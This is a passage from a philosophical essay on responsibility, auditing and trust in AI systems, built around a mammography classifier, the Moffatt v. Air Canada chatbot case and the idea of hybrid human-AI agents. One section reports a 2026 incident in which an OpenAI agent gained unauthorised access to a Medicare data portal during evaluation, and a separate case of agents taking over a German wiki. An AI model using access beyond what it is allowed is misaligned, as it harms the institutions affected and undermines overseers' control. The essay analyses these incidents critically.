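It may sometimes be unfair to hold anyone responsible for harm a machine causes. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it, as a programmer who writes a faulty rule could. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn do not meet this condition. A learning system gets much of its behaviour from data and experience, so its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. In a passage that Ryan quotes, Matthias concludes that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. The machine cannot assume responsibility either, so nobody would be responsible for some harms.

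If Matthias is right, the woman with the mammogram cannot hold the classifier responsible for a missed tumour, and she should not hold its makers responsible either.

Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. He also argues that companies will take more care if they are held responsible for harm, and that this is worth some delay. These are good reasons for making companies pay, but they do not fully answer the complaint about fairness, because wanting someone to be responsible does not show that anyone is.

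A better reply is that makers are answerable for what they control. Although a vendor cannot foresee the score its classifier will give to one woman's image, it can foresee that some scores will be wrong and estimate how many. It also decides which tests to run, when to start selling, which failures to disclose and whether to help people harmed by them. Someone who releases a product they cannot fully predict is answerable for that choice, much as the owner of an unpredictable dog is answerable for letting it off the lead. They also have a duty to test the product more thoroughly when it is less predictable.

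On this account, makers are responsible for testing, disclosure and redress, but are not necessarily to blame for every error. A vendor might test its classifier thoroughly, publish the error rates and watch for problems, and the classifier could still miss a tumour. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, and the same is true when a careful radiologist misses a tumour, as happened in the German screening programme. The hospital and the vendor could still owe the patient an explanation and possibly compensation.

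*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows how this can work in law. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not accept claims after travel, and Air Canada refused his. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

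The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. This matters for people who rely on AI, because companies may be tempted to blame users for not checking.

The case does not refute Matthias, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the chatbot may not have been the kind of learning system he had in mind. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. But the tribunal could decide whether the airline had been careful without deciding whether anyone there could have predicted the chatbot's answer. Moffatt also did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. Manzini and colleagues describe a problem of "many hands", in which one company develops a model, another turns it into a product, and it is unclear which should be held responsible for a failure. If the company that deals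 with the customer has to answer first, it can settle that question with its suppliers without involving the customer.

### A late warning

Events in 2026 tested how well developers take responsibility for systems that outsiders cannot monitor. In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions on its own to complete a task) gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an unreleased model, was researching medical spending as part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. It retrieved some non-public data, but CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

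Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team reviewed past training and evaluation runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. At least 29 days later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

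The delay is harder to excuse than the original access. Even if nobody at OpenAI intended or could have foreseen what the agent did in June, as the responsibility gap would require, people at the company knew about it by 12 August, and the model's unpredictability did not prevent them from sending a warning. Someone who fully accepts Matthias's argument can therefore still hold OpenAI responsible for the late notice.

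In fairness to OpenAI, the company told the government about the incident. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone of such breaches. A company that cared nothing for the Australian public could perhaps have kept quiet.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised, admitted that it should have handled its response better and promised to rebuild trust. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reports that it also offered resources to the affected agencies. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He said that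 OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches.

Al would expect a trustee that responds to trust to follow an apology with a change of practice. But one would expect the same from a company that faces a parliamentary inquiry and possible new laws. Australians cannot easily tell from outside whether the company is responding to trust or to pressure, but they can see whether the next warning comes sooner.

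The word "rebuild" also implies that there was trust to begin with. Services Australia had not entrusted its portal to OpenAI, and most people who use Medicare had probably never considered whether the company's experiments could affect it. They may have had what the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, whose work Ryan discusses, calls default trust, a habitual expectation that people in general will follow the rules. But OpenAI would have owed them an explanation even if they had distrusted it from the start, because a developer has to answer to anyone its system may harm, whether or not they trust it.

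In another incident that year, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company discussed it publicly only after a Reuters story. OpenAI said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

A legal deadline would help, but the public might still be unable to check whether a company met it. According to Fortune (2026), no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If Australia had applied a 15-day limit from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been about two weeks late. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki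 but would not say when, so Europeans had to trust the Commission to enforce the deadline.

### Pledges and laws

In November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not report incidents quickly. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an official review had recommended mandatory reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a little weaker wording from the recommendation, which advises the government to "consider" mandatory reporting.

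The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is close to a legal version of the reply to Matthias, since a court would consider what precautions the company took, not whether anyone there foresaw the particular act. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposal is still an option for reform.

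Some developers have volunteered for outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to outside organisations. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois SB 315, a bill, addresses independent audits through legislation instead.

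A public pledge fits the normative account of trust well because it gives people a commitment to hold the company to. If OpenAI turned its evaluators away, people could reasonably call this a breach of trust, not just a change of policy. But a pledge is easy to keep until it becomes inconvenient, and the companies made theirs while already under political pressure. A law requires less trust in the company but more in whoever enforces it.

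The value of embedded evaluators depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare incident by 12 August, but Australia would have heard sooner only if the evaluator could have persuaded the company to act or had been free to warn outsiders. Before relying on such an arrangement, one would want to know which records the evaluators can see, whom they may tell, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

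### Who checks the auditor?

Auditing does not remove the need for trust, because readers cannot tell from an auditor's report alone whether it is reliable. A patient who reads that an independent body has approved a classifier has to believe that the body's staff were competent, looked in the right places and reported what they found. Hardwig's patient had the same difficulty when she checked one doctor's opinion by asking other doctors.

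Moving some trust to an auditor can still be a large improvement. Let *c* be the probability that a vendor's claim is true before the audit, *t* the chance that the auditor passes a true claim, and *f* the chance that the auditor passes a false one. By Bayes' theorem, a claim that passes is true with probability *ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*). With invented figures of 70% for *c*, 95% for *t* and 20% for *f*, a pass raises the probability from 70% to about 92%. If the auditor passes false claims as readily as true ones, the probability stays at 70%.

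If a second auditor with the same error rates works independently and also passes the claim, the probability rises to about 98%. This increase is the main advantage of having several auditors, but it disappears if they all depend on the same information from the vendor. In the Volkswagen scandal, for example, which Manzini and colleagues mention as a betrayal of customers' trust, diesel cars contained software that recognised official laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. Researchers exposed the problem after measuring emissions on the road.

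Auditors also need skills that may be scarce. Under the Australian plans, the government's AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of models. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, responded by asking how anyone would know the assessors were capable. Assessors could show this through qualifications, published methods, and tests of how many faults they find in systems whose faults are already known. Such tests would give an estimate of *f*, but someone would have to run them honestly.

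Governments can also ask for trust without showing the evidence for it. Australia published its review's recommendations but not the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister nevertheless told Australians that the report showed how good the country's cybersecurity was, and that they should have "an enormous sense of confidence". The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves the public relying on his word.

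So auditing replaces broad trust in a company with narrower trust in auditors, whose record others can examine and who have less to gain from a favourable result. For the woman with the flagged mammogram, an audit is probably the best reason to think the vendor's figures are honest. But the audit covers the program's performance across many images, so it cannot establish whether the radiologist advising her knows when to doubt the program.

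## Trusting the human and the AI system as one agent

A radiologist who knows when to doubt a classifier has an ability that a vendor's error rates do not measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, build an account of trust around this kind of ability. They argue that when we ask about trust in AI we should ask about the person and the AI system together, provided that the person has learned to use the system well. (Andrea Ferrario also co-wrote the earlier account of simple and reflective trust, with different colleagues.)

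Ferrario and colleagues are responding to scholars who think that a sufficiently accurate AI system can be an expert and an authority, in which case people would seem to have an obligation to rely on its predictions. A radiologist whose program outperforms him would have to accept a high score even if he saw nothing in the image. Ferrario and colleagues deny that the program can be an expert, because they think expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But they keep the idea that people can be obliged to rely on a superior source, and apply it to the hybrid agent.

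### How a hybrid agent arises

The argument begins with distributed cognition, the theory that a thinking task can be spread over several people and instruments. Koskinen recounts Ronald Giere's example of the Hubble Space Telescope, where knowledge depends on the telescope, other instruments, computers and many people, and only the whole system performs the task. In the clinic, the task is to judge whether an image shows cancer, and the judgement depends on both the classifier and the radiologist. The classifier scores the image by its likeness to past mammograms. The radiologist looks again at the marked spot, compares it with the woman's earlier images and considers what kinds of harmless mark the classifier tends to flag.

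Giere accepted that cognition is distributed, but he denied that the Hubble system as a whole is an agent. He held that agents are those we can praise or blame, and in a system like Hubble's we can usually tell which person has done a job badly or which piece of equipment has failed. So the hybrid view needs a reason beyond distributed cognition for treating the radiologist and the classifier as one knower.

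Ferrario and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michel Croce's account of the virtues of collective epistemic agents and adapt it to people working with AI. An epistemic virtue is a quality that makes someone good at inquiry, such as thoroughness or openness to contrary evidence. A group can have such a quality even if its members do not. For example, a panel of doctors may be thorough because each checks something the others tend to skip.

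The adaptation is difficult because a classifier has no intellectual character to contribute. The virtue has to lie in how the radiologist and the classifier work together. Suppose the radiologist misses a faint distortion, the classifier flags it, and he re-examines the spot with an open mind. The pair has been more thorough than he was alone, partly because the classifier scores every image the same way and partly because he took the flag seriously. If he had dismissed the flag out of pride, the pair would not have been thorough, even though the classifier would have produced the same score.

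The hybrid therefore arises only after what Ferrario and colleagues call successful appropriation, in which a person makes the system part of their own practice of inquiry and uses it competently and critically. A radiologist who works with a program every day has not appropriated it if she passes along every flag it raises, or if she ignores them all.

When appropriation succeeds, the hybrid of radiologist and program can be both an expert and an authority. The patient should then place her trust in the verdict the radiologist reaches after working through the case with the program. The radiologist's first look and the program's raw score are only steps towards that verdict. Any obligation the patient has to believe a source better placed than herself also applies to this verdict.

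This trust applies to a particular person working with a particular system. An excellent radiologist who joined the hospital last week may not yet have made the hospital's classifier part of their own practice. An experienced user may be in the same position after a major update, since what they knew about the old version's mistakes may no longer hold.

### Tools as parts of a knower

The idea that a tool can be part of someone's mind comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

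In the version of the extended-mind conditions that Koskinen quotes, a tool counts as part of the user's mind only if the user endorses its information more or less automatically and does not usually scrutinize it critically. Otto meets this condition, but a radiologist who examines the image again after every flag does not. If the radiologist began to endorse the program's scores automatically, he would come closer to having an extended mind but would no longer be using the program critically. So Otto is a poor model for appropriation. Distributed cognition fits better, because people can contribute to a shared task while checking one another's work.

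Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos ask for more from the user. They work in virtue epistemology, which holds that someone knows something only if they got it right through their own ability. Pritchard describes a man called Temp who reads the temperature off a broken thermometer. A hidden helper adjusts the room's heating to match the reading, so Temp is always right. He still does not know the temperature, because his success does not come from any skill of his. Similarly, a radiologist who copies accurate scores with no idea whether they are accurate can take little credit for being right.

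Pritchard and Palermos hold that a tool can become part of a person's *cognitive character*, the stable set of abilities through which she reaches the truth. She must be able to respond if the tool goes wrong, but she does not have to watch it constantly.

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, explain how this can happen with AI. Their account is about tools in general, but it gives a fairly concrete idea of what appropriation might require. In what they call epistemic integration, a person integrates her way of using the tool, which must be reliable. The beliefs she forms with it must fit her other beliefs, and she must be able to notice if it stops working properly. Their imaginary example is EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of Saira, who is blind.

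Saira could reach this point by reflection. She is a computer engineer, so she can study EarSpeak's code and training data and learn when to expect mistakes. Or she could use it for a long time in many situations. Its reports would feed into her other beliefs, and she would gradually learn to sense when something was wrong. Naeem and Hauser expect this second route to take longer. They also accept that a system can be too opaque for the reflective route, although a user can still learn from experts and from the system's record.

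A radiologist would probably need both. He could learn before starting that the program is better at finding lobular cancers than triple-negative ones, as the German figures suggested. He could then compare his own readings with its scores and the biopsy results until he had some idea what a disagreement usually meant. His training would affect how he did this. *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (Pieper, 2025) found that AI augmented specialists and non-specialists in a radiology department in very different ways. This difference led to changes in the algorithms and in people's working routines, so a hospital should not assume that all its staff will take up and adapt a program in the same way.

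*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the extended agent, *A[E]*, that a person *A* can form by using a cognitive tool *E* from a collective agent, *A+E*. In an extended agent, the tool is not autonomous, so the person is not collaborating with it. A hybrid agent has features of both. Croce's account is about collectives, but Ferrario and colleagues deny that the classifier has the abilities it would need to be a proper member of one. *A[E]* seems to describe the radiologist's case better, because he decides what to do about the score. In the German programme, a conference of doctors made that decision, so the hybrid there would be a collective of people with a tool.

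The notation matters for responsibility. On the *A[E]* reading, only the person can answer for what the pair does, but the tool can change what he has to answer for. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. His behaviour improves after a smartwatch begins to warn him of attacks. They ask whether he deserves less credit now that self-control is easier. A similar question about blame arises in the clinic. A radiologist who misses a faint spot may have the standard excuse of an honest oversight, but he can't use that excuse for failing to look after the program has marked the spot.

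### A wider network

The radiologist and the classifier depend on many other people, and some philosophers would include those people too. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025) treat trustworthiness as a property of a network that includes developers, producers, regulators, users, the technology and the information it draws on. They take trust in the full sense to be a relation between people, and extend it to technology by analogy. Someone who trusts a program's output also trusts the process behind it and the people who designed that process. Caltagirone and colleagues want regulation to define trustworthy AI across all the actors involved, not just for the software.

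Cabitza (2025) takes a related view of intelligence, which he locates in the use of AI within collective practices and not in isolated systems.

The network view better explains some failures. When Google's mammography system moved to new sites and needed a new threshold, a radiologist could have used the program carefully and still received poor flags. The fault would have been in the installation, not in the radiologist or the program.

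But a network is a poor thing for a patient to trust, because she cannot ask it to look at her image again. Caltagirone and colleagues also concede that their approach does not settle who is legally responsible for an AI system's outputs. They recognise that reliability depends on who is using a machine and for what purpose, but they do not set out what a user must be able to do. The hybrid view does, since it makes the user's competence a condition of trust. It seems best to use the network as a list of what has to be in order before a hybrid can work well, and to keep the hybrid as the source of the verdict. The patient then knows whose judgement she is getting, and the human in the hybrid can explain it to her.

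### Answering for an opaque part

Koskinen, writing about science, doubts that a person can properly take responsibility for a whole that includes an opaque system. She accepts the common view that scientists need thick trust in their colleagues. Ordinary instruments are compatible with this trust because, although a scientist may not understand her microscope, somebody does and can answer for it. Nobody understands an essentially opaque classifier in this way. Koskinen also finds problems with both ways of developing the idea that its user could answer for it as a part of herself.

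On Palermos and Pritchard's view, the user must be able to tell when the tool goes wrong. A scientist would notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible, and she cannot follow the classifier's computation to find it.

Suppose instead that she does not need to monitor the tool at all. Clark defends this option by noting that people do not normally monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that scientists treat memory more strictly than other people do. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections as evidence without question. A scientist also has to justify her claims in public, with reasons that do not depend on what went on in her head. A claim from an opaque classifier may have no such justification. Clark thinks people should take care when they first adopt a tool, but Koskinen doubts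 that they fully can when neither they nor anyone they trust can understand how it works.

How much this matters in the clinic depends on what the radiologist finds when he looks again. If he sees a faint distortion, he can show it to a colleague, and a biopsy can settle whether it is cancer. The classifier helped him find the spot, but his reasons for suspecting cancer no longer depend on the classifier. Koskinen accepts such cases because she agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI to suggest a hypothesis and then justify it by other means.

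If he looks again and still sees nothing, his only basis for recommending a biopsy is the program's record. He can't give a reason specific to this image. A low score would raise the same problem if a hospital let it replace a human reading, because nobody would have looked for independent evidence.

Even so, he can take some responsibility. He can tell the patient that he sees no tumour, that the program has found cancers radiologists missed, and that most of its flags are false alarms. He can take responsibility for having checked that the program's record covers women like her, and for deciding to rely on that record. The vendor could give the same reply. This is a weaker responsibility than Koskinen asks for, but it seems to be enough for honest advice.

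The reply does not fully address choices about which errors are worse. Scientists have to make these choices, and Koskinen points out that an opaque system can in effect make them without anyone being able to take informed responsibility. The hospital chooses what score counts as a flag, but perhaps nobody chose that the program should be better at finding one kind of tumour than another. If testing has revealed that difference, the radiologist can warn the patient about it, but he cannot defend it as a decision someone made.

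### Faults the user stops noticing

Michael Wheeler, whose view Naeem and Hauser discuss, worries about people using AI as easily as a skilled carpenter uses a hammer, thinking about the nail and not the tool. A user who no longer attends to a system is less likely to notice its errors and may come to believe them. Wheeler recommended designing systems based on deep neural networks so that users remain aware of them, although he later seemed to favour a balance. His worry is a problem for the hybrid view because it suggests that the more smoothly the radiologist and the program work together, the less able the radiologist is to catch the program's mistakes.

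Naeem and Hauser reply that people rarely use an obviously unreliable tool without thinking about it. They imagine an early EarSpeak that fails to announce doors. Its user, Amna, keeps bumping into doors and has to stay alert. Eventually she learns to believe the device when it names an object and to draw no conclusion when it is silent. The device is still faulty, but her way of using it has become reliable, and she can now follow this rule without effort.

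Naeem and Hauser also argue that someone can use a tool without thinking about it and still notice when it fails. For example, if a surgical program recommends that a cardiologist cut a vein she knows she must protect, she will suspect the program. Her knowledge is a *rebutting defeater*, which is evidence that a particular belief is false. An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that the source is unreliable, such as a flickering calculator display. Experts have more rebutting defeaters in their own field, so Naeem and Hauser want only specialists to use specialised systems. They also suggest that systems should report confidence levels and fail in ways that users will notice.

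These suggestions help less with errors that look normal. Small changes to a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a right-of-way sign, and a driver who relies on the system would have no particular reason to doubt the result. Naeem and Hauser accept that systems prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable while people use them.

Errors in mammography are often subtle in this way. A low score on an image with a hidden tumour looks like a correct low score. Saira finds out about a missed table as soon as she walks into it, but a radiologist may never hear about a missed cancer if the woman goes to another hospital. He could become comfortable with the program without getting better at telling when it is wrong. Long use is therefore a poor sign of appropriation unless somebody reports the outcomes to him, including the cancers that appeared after low scores.

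A radiologist could also benefit from Amna's rule by treating a high score as a reason to look again but never treating a low score as a reason to look less carefully. The German programme followed something close to this rule, since a low score could not keep a suspicious case out of the conference. The disadvantage is that software used this way only adds to the doctors' work.

Even with such a rule, the radiologist needs his own knowledge to weigh against the program's output. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who navigates a city very well with an app but would have almost no navigation skills without it. She forms an extended agent with the app, but she has little independent basis for questioning its directions. A radiologist who let his own skill decline would be in the same position. So Wheeler's worry does not rule out hybrid agents, but it means the human must stay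 good at the task, which may be hard if the software is there to save time.

### The decision inside the hybrid

The patient can ask whether to trust the hybrid of radiologist and classifier. The radiologist cannot use this question to decide what to do about a flag, because he is part of the hybrid. When the classifier gives a score of 10 and he sees nothing, the hybrid has no verdict until he decides how much weight to give the score. Telling him to trust the hybrid would therefore amount to telling him to trust whatever he was about to decide.

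Appropriation requires the user to rely on the classifier to the right degree, so the user needs evidence about it before the two form a hybrid agent. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* starts from the similar idea that a physician should have a well-grounded belief in an AI system's trustworthiness before using its predictions in clinical decisions. Evidence for that belief would include the tests and records that computational reliabilism recommends, and much of it concerns the classifier on its own. Treating the human and the system as one agent therefore still leaves the question of whether to trust the system itself.

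A defender could reply that the same is true of a single person. A radiologist whose eyesight is getting worse has to decide how far to rely on his eyes, but it does not follow that his patients are trusting his eyes instead of him. This is a good reply for the patient, since it shows that a knower can be the right object of trust even when the reliability of some of its parts is in question. But it doesn't help the radiologist decide how far to rely on the classifier. The classifier also differs from his eyes in a practical way, because the hospital can switch it off or replace it.

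So the hybrid view answers the patient's question better than it answers the radiologist's. But it is incomplete even for her, because she cannot observe whether he has appropriated the program or merely works next to it, and he may not be the best judge of that himself. She depends on the hospital to have trained him and checked his work with the program, so trust in an institution supports her trust in the hybrid.

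### A human in name only

A hospital could claim to have a hybrid agent when its radiologist does little more than sign what the program produces. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person in this position can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

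One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made the operators think it had closed. They still received much of the blame. Another case is the crash of an Air France jet in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control after suddenly having to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying without it. The operators made mistakes in both cases, but the design of the system helped cause them.

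The hybrid view could make such blame easier to assign, because it treats the person and the machine as one agent in which only the person can answer for the result. A radiologist who has to approve hundreds of scores in a shift, without time to look at the images properly, would be a convenient person to blame for a missed tumour. Avoiding this requires limiting the hybrid to cases where the human has enough control to justify the responsibility. Elish's cases are then a reason not to apply the term "hybrid agent" to many arrangements that include a human.

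Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, contains a partial test of this. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. These requirements come quite close to describing competent and critical use.

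However, Article 14 mainly concerns what the design makes possible. A radiologist may be able to override the score but have a manager who complains whenever he does. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That support ought to include enough time to disagree with the program.

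In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how to treat a decision that is formally a person's but largely determined by an automated score. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. Who had made the decision mattered because EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

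In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the agency had produced the score.

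The ruling is about credit and data protection, so it does not settle who decides in a hospital. Its useful idea is to look at how much the score influences decisions in practice and to give less weight to the presence of a human at the end. But we cannot judge from influence alone whether the human is contributing, because careful and careless reviewers will both nearly always agree with a score that is nearly always right.

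A better test is whether the human disagrees with the system more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Let *u* be the share of correct flags that the reviewer upholds, and *v* the share of false ones. By Bayes' theorem, upholding a flag multiplies the odds that it means cancer by *u*/*v*. If the reviewer upholds every flag or rejects flags at random, the ratio is 1 and the review adds no information.

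The German conference did much better than this. It recalled 149 of the 861 women whose cases reached it on the software's score alone, and ten of the 149 had cancer. If none of the other 712 women had cancer, *u* was 100% and *v* was 139 out of 851, or about 16%, so the review multiplied the odds by about six. If the conference had dismissed ten cancers, the review would still have multiplied the odds by about three. It would have left the odds unchanged if the conference had dismissed about 48.

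A hospital could estimate *u* and *v* for its own radiologists by mixing old images with known outcomes into their work and deliberately giving some of those images false flags. If a radiologist upholds the false flags as often as the correct ones, his patients are relying on the classifier alone, even though he signs the report.

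## Can an AI system be an expert or an authority?

Little might be lost by relying on the classifier alone if it were an expert on mammograms, or an authority whose verdict the patient had good reason to accept. Someone who trusts the system itself may be willing to call it an authority in its own right, while someone who trusts its makers will probably say that any authority it has comes from the makers. Ferrario and colleagues think that a person and a system can be an expert together, but that the system alone cannot.

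### Experts and authorities

In everyday speech, "expert" and "authority" mean much the same thing. Philosophers who separate them usually treat expertise as competence above an absolute threshold, so whether someone is an expert doesn't depend on who consults them. Epistemic authority is relative to a person. A source is an authority for someone if it is better placed than she is to reach the truth in some domain and can help her reach it.

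Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, gives two examples of the difference between an expert and an authority. In the first, a boy thinks that fish breathe by surfacing once a day, at night, when nobody can catch them. His grandmother knows little zoology, but enough to give him a better explanation, so she is an authority for him without being an expert. In the second, a physicist called Professor Ivory Tower is a leading expert in quantum mechanics, but she is not, in the full sense, an authority for anyone, because she has no students and shares her results with nobody.

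Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert, the most influential one, requires her to have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do. It also sets a minimum, since the number of her true beliefs must be very substantial. David Coady would drop the minimum. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce uses the case of Emma to illustrate their disagreement. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook and belongs to a closed community under a faith healer. She can count as the community's expert under Coady's definition but not under Goldman's. Without the minimum, a mediocre AI classifier of medical scans could likewise count as an expert wherever there was no radiologist.

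### Jäger's definition of authority

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) defines authority more exactly. A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S if and only if S correctly believes that A is prepared to help her achieve her epistemic goals and is able to do so because it is in a substantially better epistemic position than she is. Authority in this sense is relative to a domain, a time, and an epistemic good such as knowledge or understanding.

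Because authority is relative to a domain, a classifier can be an authority on some cancers and not on others. If larger studies confirmed that the German programme's software is better than radiologists at finding lobular cancers but worse with triple-negative ones, a radiologist could recognise it as an authority on lobular cancers only. Authority is also relative to a time, so it can lapse. Jäger borrows an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating her as an authority. A classifier could lose its authority when a hospital changes its scanners and nobody resets the threshold.

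S must believe that A can help, and the belief must be true. A charlatan with devoted followers is therefore not an authority, and an excellent classifier is not an authority for a radiologist who doubts it. Jäger would call that classifier a *de facto* authority, because it is superior but unrecognised. Since authority requires recognition, it does not always pass along a chain. A patient may recognise a radiologist who recognises the classifier, but never have heard of the classifier herself. The classifier is then an authority for the radiologist but not for the patient, even though its superiority over the patient is much greater.

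The word "substantially" also excludes small advantages. Jäger notes that if A is right 80% of the time and S 78%, we would not normally call A an authority for S. Nor would a program that slightly outperforms a radiologist on average be an authority for that radiologist. The gap between expert and novice can also be too large, since experts often rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that a novice cannot follow.

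The phrase "able and prepared to help" is the hardest to apply to a machine. A classifier is able to help, in that it returns a useful score for an image. If "prepared" means willing, the classifier is not prepared. If it means only that help is available on request, the classifier is prepared for as long as the hospital keeps it running.

Jäger was mainly describing people. He accepts that we also attribute authority to instruments, theories and traditions, but suggests that the authority of people is more fundamental because people produce these things. This fits the view that trust belongs with the makers. But it applies better to a textbook, which passes on what its authors knew, than to a classifier, which may find a tumour that nobody at the vendor could have found.

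### Research and teaching

Croce argues that accuracy does not make someone an expert. He imagines Denny, a ski instructor with an exceptional memory who helps his brother cheat in a physiology exam. The exam will draw 100 multiple-choice questions from a list of 10,000 that every candidate has, so Denny memorises every question and answer on the list. His brother passes with distinction. Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and a large number in absolute terms, but Croce thinks he is clearly not an expert because he understands none of them.

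Croce therefore requires an expert to understand the domain better than most people do. Following Catherine Elgin, he measures understanding in three ways. Breadth is a person's ability to fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs about the subject. Depth is the number of beliefs she has and the connections she can draw between them. Significance is her ability to appreciate why a fact matters, not just that it is true.

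Croce thinks an expert's function is to contribute to the progress of a field. Understanding the field may not be enough for this, because it also takes *research-oriented abilities* such as curiosity, thoroughness, creativity, perseverance and open-mindedness. An authority needs *novice-oriented abilities* to help laypeople, such as noticing what a layperson needs to know, judging how much she can follow, and asking questions that let her work out the answer herself. A great researcher may be a hopeless teacher, and Croce thinks such a person would do more good by sticking to research.

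Croce's standard for expertise is demanding. He accepts that if a car accident leaves a distinguished scholar unable to do research, she has lost the capacity that defines an expert, even if she remembers everything she knew. A radiologist who has read images superbly for thirty years but never settled an open question in radiology might not qualify either. Croce could answer that the radiologist has the capacity but has not used it. If the radiologist lacks it, the standard excludes many people whom patients call experts, and a classifier that fails to meet it would be no worse than they are in this respect.

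### The argument that AI systems are not experts

Ferrario and colleagues also draw on virtue epistemology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert must stand in a certain relation to understanding and must have certain intellectual abilities.
2. AI systems do not stand in that relation to understanding.
3. AI systems do not manifest those abilities.
4. So AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions are.

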